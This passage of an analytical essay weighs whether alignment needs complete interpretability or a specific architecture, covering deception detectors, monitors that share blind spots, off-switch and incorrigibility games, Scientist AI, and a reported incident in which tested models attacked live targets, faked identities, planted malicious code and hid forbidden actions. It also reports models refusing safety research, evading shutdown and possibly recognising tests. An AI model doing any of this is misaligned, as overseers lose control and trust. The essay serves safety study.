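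This supports steps 1 to 4 but weakens step 6, because the researchers needed only one direction in a network they mostly didn't understand. Nanda concluded that the field's long effort towards near-complete understanding had been useless for this purpose. The researchers also tested the model by changing something inside it and then measuring its behaviour, so the evidence of misalignment still came from what the model did.

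### The case for aiming at full understanding

Gao published his reply within a week of DeepMind's announcement. He compared black-box testing to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which is slow and often misleading. He likened full understanding to using a proper debugger, which can show at once that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. He also argued that people who know why an alignment method works are more likely to notice when a new kind of model is about to break it.

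Gao could point to progress. A 2022 study examined how a small language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Its explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out many of the model's other components. He and his colleagues have since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

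However, they did this in models they had trained from scratch to have few connections, which are easier to explain than models built for other purposes. Gao's next target is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018. In January 2026 other researchers published a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 weights that still had no full explanation. Gao concedes that fully understanding neural networks "might not even be possible", but defends the attempt because success would be very valuable. He doesn't claim that safety is impossible without full understanding.

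Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks mechanistic interpretability is a bad bet. In a 2025 article, he and Laura Hiscott compared AI models to other complex systems, such as the weather, that people can't usefully explain part by part. They doubted that anyone could explain a multi-terabyte model briefly enough for a person to grasp, and recommended starting with the larger patterns in a network's activations. When DeepMind changed direction, Hendrycks said the outcome had been entirely foreseeable.

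Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about compression is strong if one person has to hold the whole explanation in mind, but weaker if a computer can store it and people can consult the parts they need. Those people would then face the commenter's problem of showing that no other part matters. The slow progress Hendrycks and Hiscott point to also doesn't rule out a method that nobody has tried.

The two camps disagree more about where to direct effort than about safety. DeepMind's researchers don't want ambitious work to stop. Another commenter, who defended that work, also praised pragmatic work but worried that its tools would stop being useful as developers optimised against them. Someone who understands the cause of a problem can try to fix it directly, while a detector may only show that something is wrong.

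### Are neurons readable after all?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its early evidence about neurons that appear to detect several unrelated things. He thinks most of them started by detecting one thing and came to detect related things during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly and may not need to untangle them first.

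In early checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations separately. He estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The Information covered the newer work in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, and Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis.

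A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides firmer measurements. AI agents experimented on the neurons of a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and wrote a short description of each one they studied. Using only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched neurons off and replaced them with simulations based on the descriptions, the simulations undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

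These impressive results weaken Nanda's pessimism about how much of a network people can read, but complete understanding would still be hard to reach. If 3% of the halves remain unexplained, a network with a million neurons has 60,000 unexplained halves. Knowing what each neuron responds to also isn't enough to know what they do together, just as an auditor can't tell from a list of every employee's duties whether the company is committing fraud. And activations that barely affect average performance could still matter in the rare situation where a model deceives someone.

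### Translating activations into English

Other new tools are not meant to explain the whole mechanism. A natural language autoencoder, for example, consists of two models. One turns a set of activations into a description in English, and the other reconstructs the activations from the description. Researchers train them together to make the reconstruction as close to the original as possible.

Developers already use these descriptions in audits before they release models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports one case in which Anthropic found descriptions that characterised a model's cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection. The paper introduces tests of whether such tools can reveal useful things, for example that a model is presenting information as fact while representing it as made up. The tools also produce claims that the activations don't support,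 and the paper describes further training meant to reduce them.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a good description, because the two models could settle on wording that works as a code without describing the activation accurately. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites early evidence of this. In one experiment, the descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better than the descriptions at classifying the same activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same objection.

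Partial interpretability tools can be informative without completely explaining a model, and they are improving quickly. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) uses a natural language autoencoder to work out what a model was trained to do before the model produces any words. The tool beat a black-box method at detecting models that narrow training had made broadly misaligned, but it did not match the best methods for comparing a model's internals before and after training. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes an improved version of another tool, the Jacobian lens, which lists concepts that a model represents partway through its computation.

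### What a partial detector can establish

Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a new model is deceptive. They have a detector that flags 95% of deceptive models and 1% of honest ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 would be deceptive, and 5 of those would pass. Of the 900 honest ones, 891 would pass. So if a model passes, the chance that it is deceptive is 5/896, or about 0.6%. If it is flagged, the chance is 95/104, or about 91%.

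The detector cuts the risk by a factor of nearly 18, and its designers don't need to understand anything about the rest of the network. If a second detector had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, only 0.25 deceptive models in 1,000 would pass both, along with about 882 honest ones. The remaining risk would be about 0.03%.

But the mistakes probably won't be independent. Suppose that one deceptive model in five uses a method of deception that none of the detectors can see. Then 20 of the 100 deceptive models pass however many detectors the developers use:

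| Result | Chance that the model is deceptive |
|---|---|
| Before any test | 10% |
| Passes one detector | 0.6% |
| Passes two detectors with independent mistakes | 0.03% |
| Passes any number of detectors with the shared blind spot | At least 2% |

The detectors could easily share blind spots, because researchers may build them all from the same sparse autoencoder or test them on models in which they planted the deception. In the second case, the 95% would apply to planted deception, and the detectors might do much worse on deception that developed by accident.

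This is a good argument for combining methods that fail in different ways. Nanda calls it the Swiss cheese model, because several slices can cover each other's holes. For example, probes use little enough compute to run all the time, and a suspicious result can trigger a slower check that uses more. A complete explanation would have no blind spot, but researchers would need to know that it was complete. If they were wrong, their confidence in it could be worse than an acknowledged 2%.

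### When models stop showing their reasoning

Much current monitoring relies on reading the reasoning models write as they work through a problem. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that this reasoning is becoming less dependable for oversight, and that no other method can yet fully replace it.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the past year it has turned to work likely to help with safety now or within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another is that AI systems have attacked real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were computing when they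 did so.

The case for interpretability gets stronger as visible reasoning becomes less useful. If a model no longer writes down its plans, its activations may be the only place to find them before it acts. But this does little to support the demand for complete interpretability. Because the need is urgent, the team at Anthropic moved effort away from complete understanding and towards tools that can catch some problems soon. The decline of written reasoning also doesn't show that interpretability will work, since both could fall short.

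### How the claim does on the six tests

The claim has no agreed definition of "complete" and no stated level of confidence that people need to reach. The goal also varies, since finding deception is different from ruling it out. In an exercise that Amodei describes, one group at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, and several other groups found it, some with the help of interpretability tools, although none of them had a complete account of the model.

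The ingredient is an explanation that people or their tools possess, so designers don't have to build it into the model. But they can make the explanation easier to find, as Gao's team did by training networks with fewer connections. Arguing for networks that are easier to explain might be more useful than insisting on a full explanation of whatever network training produces.

The claim fails the test about untried alternatives. Step 5 relies on the weaknesses of behavioural tests, but the steering test on Sonnet 4.5 showed that a simple new combination of methods can quickly change what those tests reveal. Step 3 needs checking as a proof's premise would, although the claim offers no proof. That step becomes doubtful once developers train a model against the tool used to read it.

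Defenders of complete interpretability haven't said what evidence would persuade them that partial understanding is enough. Tests on models with planted deception could help settle whether it is, as long as the people designing the detectors don't know how others planted the deception.

The same reasoning supports rival ingredients. If deception could be hiding in any neuron that nobody has explained, it could also appear on any input that nobody has tested, which would make exhaustive testing necessary. Complete interpretability might not avoid this problem, because someone can understand every part of a machine and still not foresee what it will do in a situation they haven't considered.

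The claim that finding deception requires complete interpretability is refuted, at least for planted examples. The claim that ruling deception out requires it is too vague to score until its defenders say how small the remaining risk must be. If they require near-certainty about a system more intelligent than its examiners, the claim is still open. The weaker claim, that access to a model's internals can expose problems that don't show in its behaviour, is true even when researchers understand only a small part of those internals.

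## The claim that alignment requires a particular architecture

Proofs and interpretability tools are ways of checking an AI system. Some researchers would rather change the system's architecture, or overall design, so that there is less to check. Stuart Russell, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus each favour a different architecture, but they mostly avoid claiming that only their own can be safe.

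### Machines that are unsure what people want

Russell thinks it is a mistake to give a machine a fixed objective, because people can't write down everything they care about. He proposes assistance games, in which a machine tries to get a person what they want without knowing exactly what that is, and learns about it from the person's behaviour. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, uses a very small game of this kind to study whether a robot would let someone switch it off.

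The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the robot assigns a 0.6 chance to the action being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 chance to it being worth −20, and the person knows which value is correct.

- **Act at once:** 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- **Switch itself off:** 0
- **Defer to the person:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6

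The robot does best by deferring, even with a 40% chance of being switched off, because it cares only about the person's good and the person presses the switch only when the action would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the person always chooses correctly and the robot thinks the action could do either good or harm. The robot also has to treat the person's choice as evidence about the action. If it treated a press of the switch as random, deferring would never beat the better of its other two options.

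Real people make mistakes. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 6 − 14e in the example, which is better than switching off as long as e is below 43%. The limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which the robot stops deferring |
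|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

Sometimes a robot is right not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. Designers also can't just make the robot as unsure as possible about what people want, because a robot that has no idea is useless.

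According to the paper's abstract, a robot "needs to be uncertain" if it is to want to keep its off switch, and uncertainty "leads to safer designs". The conclusion calls systems with this uncertainty a promising area for research. Only the first of these three statements is a necessity claim, and it applies only to wanting to keep a switch in this game. Even there it has an exception, since a robot that was certain of its objective would still tolerate a switch controlled by a perfectly rational person.

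### When the robot is wrong about people

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if the designers make a mistake. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a technical name for this kind of game. In Carey's example, a safe action is always worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person wants. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code, so it counts the possible loss of 50 as a gain of 54.

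The faulty robot is still unsure what the person wants, but this doesn't help, because the risky action looks best to it either way. It takes that action whatever anyone tells it, even when ordered to shut down. In 5% of games the person loses 50 points as a result, which averages 2.5 points per game across all games. The other games can't make up for that, since none of them earns more than 2.

A robot with a hard-coded rule to obey shutdown orders does much better, averaging 0.9 points. But the faulty robot avoids the places where someone could press the button if it can, and the average becomes negative again. Carey also tried rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward made even the working robot switch itself off. When the reward exactly matched what the robot would lose, the robot would avoid the button for a trivial gain.

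Carey concludes that the theorems about uncertain robots "are no substitute for a working shutdown button" unless designers get everything right. A guarantee that depended only on one small verified module would be more useful.

Deference may also be temporary. Suppose the robot in the first example reads the person's diary and becomes certain whether the action is worth +10 or −20. It can then act in the good case, stop in the bad one and earn the same average of +6 without asking anybody. Once a machine has learned everything it expects to learn about what people want, it has no more reason to let them correct it. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. It is harmless if the robot has learned correctly, but if it has misread the diary, people need the off switch and the robot is sure that they don't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a version of this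 problem in which the robot first disables the switch, then learns about people from some other source and decides what to do.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that an assistant can't become certain of someone's goal by watching them take an action that would be equally sensible under another goal. For example, if an assistant thinks someone is equally likely to want tea or coffee, seeing them fill a kettle doesn't help it tell which.

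### Objective-driven AI

LeCun (2024) asked for advanced AI systems that are controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he added that developers rely on fine-tuning, meaning further training, for language models.

LeCun's alternative is objective-driven AI, which has a world model that predicts the results of a sequence of actions and a cost function that scores the prediction. *Objective-Driven AI*, Demin's notes on a 2023 talk, explains that the system searches for the lowest-cost actions while it is running, not during training. Guardrails are extra costs or limits that designers add.

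For example, a kitchen robot has to carry a pan of boiling water to the table. It loses 1 point for each second it takes and 1,000 points for passing within a metre of a child. The direct route takes 8 seconds but goes past a child, so the robot would lose 1,008 points. A detour takes 15 seconds and would lose it only 15, so it takes the detour. It doesn't need training on thousands of near misses, and nobody can persuade it to ignore the rule. But if its world model fails to predict that the child will run across the kitchen, the robot will calculate a loss of only 8 points for the direct route and take it. And if the designers forgot to add a penalty for endangering the dog, the robot will carry boiling water over it.

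According to *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, LeCun's plan includes cost terms for safety but doesn't specify what they are. *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that nobody knows how to write a built-in cost function that gives strong reason to expect an AI to be both controllable and capable of difficult scientific work. It also argues that an AI built on LeCun's rough ideas would probably try to escape human control. This is the same specification problem that formal verification faces, except that here the specification is built into the machine as its motivation.

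LeCun says we need systems that are safe by design, which is not quite the same as saying we need his design. He has also called language models a dead end, but according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he meant only as a route to superintelligence. In the same summary, he compares AI safety to aeroplane safety and expects good engineering to make major harm extremely unlikely. He is claiming that safe design can work, which doesn't imply that every other approach fails.

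He does have an argument that language models can't become reliable. If each piece of text has a probability e of being wrong, an answer of n pieces is entirely correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 0.1%, that probability is 37% for 1,000 pieces and less than 0.01% for 10,000. But the formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects one. Language models now routinely find and fix their own mistakes, and have written long proofs that a proof checker accepts. The formula therefore doesn't rule out a safe language model.

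### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system without goals that explains the world and estimates probabilities but doesn't try to change anything. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that checks an AI agent's actions before the agent takes them, much like the gatekeepers in guaranteed safe AI.

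Scientist AI is meant to avoid two parts of current training that Bengio blames for the misbehaviour of AI agents. Models learn to imitate text by people who have goals, including staying alive, and then reinforcement learning rewards them for getting results.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Scientist AI pipeline separates what people write from whether it is true. Suppose a drug company writes on its website that its new drug is safe. A language model learns to write sentences like that. The Scientist AI pipeline instead records as a fact that the company *wrote* that the drug is safe. It treats "the drug is safe" as a separate hypothesis that might explain why the company wrote it. Another is "the company wants to sell the drug". A neural network called the Predictor estimates how likely each hypothesis is,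 given all the data. Users can then ask whether the drug is safe and get an estimate, rather than what a company would say about it.

The other safeguard is that developers train the Predictor only to fit a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after people use its predictions. Such rewards might teach it to distort its predictions, just as a weather forecaster whose pay went up when road accidents fell might exaggerate the risk of ice.

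Ordinary software then determines what to do with each prediction. It queries the Predictor for the probability of harm if the system gives the answer and if it gives none. If the answer would raise that probability from 0.1% to 1%, the odds of harm would rise about tenfold, and a system that allows at most a twofold increase would withhold the answer.

The main theorem puts an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

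P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

To find R, we group randomly initialised Predictors by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion, the limit on the dangerous share after training is one in a million when C is 1,000 and one in ten when C is 100 million.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a Predictor would have to underestimate harm many times, in a coordinated way, to bring about a planned disaster. If it took 20 wrong approvals, each with an independent 1% chance, the probability would be 1 in 10⁴⁰. But one hidden mechanism in the network could cause all 20, and then they wouldn't be independent. Bengio and colleagues reply that networks with such a mechanism are also rare, and that there is no reason to expect training to favour them. This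 is plausible, but it concerns the sizes of R and C, and nobody has measured either in a working system.

They say the theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data, deliberate misuse, interactions between several Predictors, or agents that people build on top of one. They have specified what the step that turns raw text into recorded claims must do, but have no complete algorithm for it. They admit that the Predictor might have beliefs it can't express in words. The 2025 paper acknowledges that people could turn such a system into an agent, as Hatfield-Dodds warned about tools in general.

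LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build Scientist AI, has funding to test whether the idea works. In July 2026 it announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate the main components at scale (LawZero, 2026). In September Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026).

Bengio and his colleagues mostly describe Scientist AI as a safer option, calling it a "safer path" in the 2025 paper and a "potential solution" in the 2026 one. The strongest wording comes in a September 2026 essay, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, where Bengio wrote that misbehaviour could become more severe "unless we revisit the principles" behind the training of the most advanced models. He is calling for new training principles, and Scientist AI is only one way to get them. At least one person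 at LawZero also seems to think other designs could be safe, telling The Logic that staff would be "opening champagne bottles" if everyone else's models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's.

### Hybrid systems

Marcus, who argues that intelligence needs hybrid systems, has made a similar argument about safety. In *Rebooting AI* (2019), he and Ernest Davis argued that people can't trust machines that don't understand the world, and that deep learning alone won't provide that understanding. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus proposed that a hybrid of learning, explicit knowledge and reasoning "could provide the substrate" for more robust AI. That wording presents the design as promising, not as required. The proposal is also about robustness, which isn't quite the same as alignment, since a robust system can reliably pursue the wrong goal.

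In a hybrid used as a safety measure, a neural network interprets the situation and an explicit program enforces the rules. A company might let an AI agent pay its bills but have a program block any payment above $1,000 that lacks a manager's approval. The program will enforce this limit every time, which no current network can be guaranteed to do. The agent could still pay a fraudulent bill for $4,000 in five instalments of $800. If the company adds a rule against paying fraudulent bills, it will need a way to recognise fraud, probably another neural network. If that network misses 2% of frauds, the program will let those payments through, however strictly it enforces the rule.

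The misbehavior of AI agents so far is weak evidence that alignment requires a hybrid architecture, because many of those agents were already hybrids by the definition Marcus used when he said Claude Code vindicated him. Marcus could fairly answer that they were the wrong kind of hybrid, because they used symbolic components to act but had too few to check their actions. But then he would need a narrower definition of "hybrid" for his claim about safety than for his claim about intelligence.

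### Hinton's mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, came closest to saying outright that alignment requires one particular ingredient. At a conference in August 2025, he suggested giving AI maternal instincts. He said a mother controlled by her baby is "the only model we have" of a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one (Fortune, 2025). He called this "the only good outcome", according to Entrepreneur, and admitted that he didn't know how to build it.

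Newell and Simon reasoned in much the same way about symbols, from one known kind of general intelligence and the lack of a successful rival. Hinton likewise reasons from one known kind of relationship, that of mother and child, and the lack of a rival. Both arguments treat the only known example as the only one there is. Newell and Simon had working programs to support their claim, but no one has a working example of a maternal superintelligence.

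Hinton's example may not be the only one. The single-celled parasite *Toxoplasma* has some control over a far more intelligent creature, since it can make infected mice less afraid of cats, though that is no model for human welfare. The example of mothers is also imperfect. A baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but she decides what it eats and where it lives. Her care is the product of a very long evolutionary history that no AI shares.

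*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) tries to make the idea precise in a simplified, finite world. It studies how someone might raise the machine before it takes on the mother's role, and how a sense of what is acceptable could survive further learning. It keeps the off switch separate from the machine's care for others. Hinton seems to value the switch less. He prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because, as TechCentral.ie quotes him, "you can't fire your mother".

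### Aligning the systems we have

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that work on alignment should start with existing techniques. His reason was that people might build human-level AI by using known techniques on a larger scale, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He called this prosaic AI. He thought that nobody would know how to align it, and that building it wouldn't necessarily make the problem any easier.

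Christiano's forecast has held up well, since the most capable systems of 2026 are large neural networks that developers train with extensions of familiar methods. That is a reason to study those networks, but Christiano didn't claim that they would be safe. A new architecture prevents harm only if it becomes as capable as its rivals or developers use it to restrain them.

Some of the evidence on current models is encouraging. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to help with the research. UK AISI describes such tests as still at an early stage, because it is much harder to find out what a model *will* do than what it can do.

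The July 2026 incident shows that current methods still need much improvement. In its technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges, with no known harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) mentions fake identities created to deceive people and an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, published that October, Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". When UK AISI replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so the decline in attacks may reflect better alignment or only a better ability to recognize tests.

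This refutes any claim that current training produces models that always stay within bounds. It does not show whether better training of the same kind of model could produce them.

### One incident, five explanations

Supporters of every proposal could cite the July incident as evidence that they were right. To conclude that their own design is necessary, they would also have to show that all the others fail.

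| Design | How its supporters could explain the incident | What would have to be true for every rival to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about preferences | The agent was too sure of its task to stop and ask | No machine accepts correction reliably because of training, hard-coded rules or a lack of goals |
| Objective-driven AI | No explicit cost ruled out real targets | Designers can make limits reliable only by writing them into a planner's costs |
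| Scientist AI | Training had rewarded the agent for results | Every way of training agents produces dangerous goals, and no other kind of overseer catches them |
| Hybrid systems | No explicit rules checked the agent's commands | Neural networks can't learn to follow rules reliably, and only symbolic rules can restrain them |
| Maternal instincts | The agent didn't care about the people it attacked | Nothing except care can restrain a machine more intelligent than people |

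The incident doesn't help us choose between these explanations, because all five fit it. There are also simpler remedies. The testers could have left internet access off. And since Mythos 5 often recognised harmful attacks when asked about them directly, a second copy of the model might have blocked many of them if asked about each action first. Both copies might miss the same attacks, so this could fail too, but researchers can test it without inventing a new architecture.

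To compare the designs, researchers would have to build two of them with similar abilities and give both the same test. If both behaved well, neither design would be necessary for good behavior on that test. Nobody has yet built an assistance-game robot, an objective-driven planner or a Scientist AI that can do what Mythos 5 does.

Some of these designs work well together. For example, a Scientist AI could check a hybrid agent's actions, and an objective-driven planner could be unsure about its own objectives. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio wrote that he eventually wants to explore how to build safe agents on top of Scientist AI. But no system as a whole can both have no goals and care for people like a mother, or be both easy to switch off and impossible to fire. If alignment required two ingredients that no system can combine, it would be impossible. So when two claims require incompatible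 ingredients, anyone who thinks alignment is possible must reject at least one of them.

### Applying the six tests

The designs have different goals, so they aren't competing to meet one standard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want a robot that lets people switch it off. Bengio and colleagues want a low probability of coordinated harm, and they state which other harms they exclude. LeCun suggests a standard by comparison with aeroplanes but doesn't specify it.

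Designers may not have to build the ingredients into an agent. Language models often request confirmation before deleting someone's files, although nobody gave them an explicit probability distribution over what people want. Developers can also add an ingredient from outside by putting a Scientist AI or a set of symbolic rules around somebody else's agent.

None of the arguments rules out untried alternatives. Two of the proposals have theorems behind them, but each theorem depends on a premise that may not hold for a real machine. The off-switch game requires the robot's beliefs about people to be roughly right, and the Scientist AI theorem requires C × R to be small.

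Of the five, only LawZero's staff have come close to saying what would show that their design is unnecessary, in their remark about champagne. Hinton's claim is weakest on this point, because if a superintelligent machine without maternal instincts treated people well, his supporters could easily decide that it had those instincts after all.

Hinton and Bengio also use the same reasoning to support rival ingredients. Both worry that a capable agent will try to stay alive and gain control, because doing so helps with almost any goal. Bengio concludes that we should build systems without goals, while Hinton concludes that we should build systems that care about us deeply. Zadeh and Cheeseman disagreed in the same way about vague words.

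The claim that alignment strictly requires any one of these architectures is still open, because nobody can yet certify a highly capable system as aligned, whatever its design. Russell, LeCun, Bengio and Marcus mostly make weaker claims. The best supported of these, from the off-switch game, is that a machine has a reason to let people correct it if it is unsure what they want and is right about how they make decisions.
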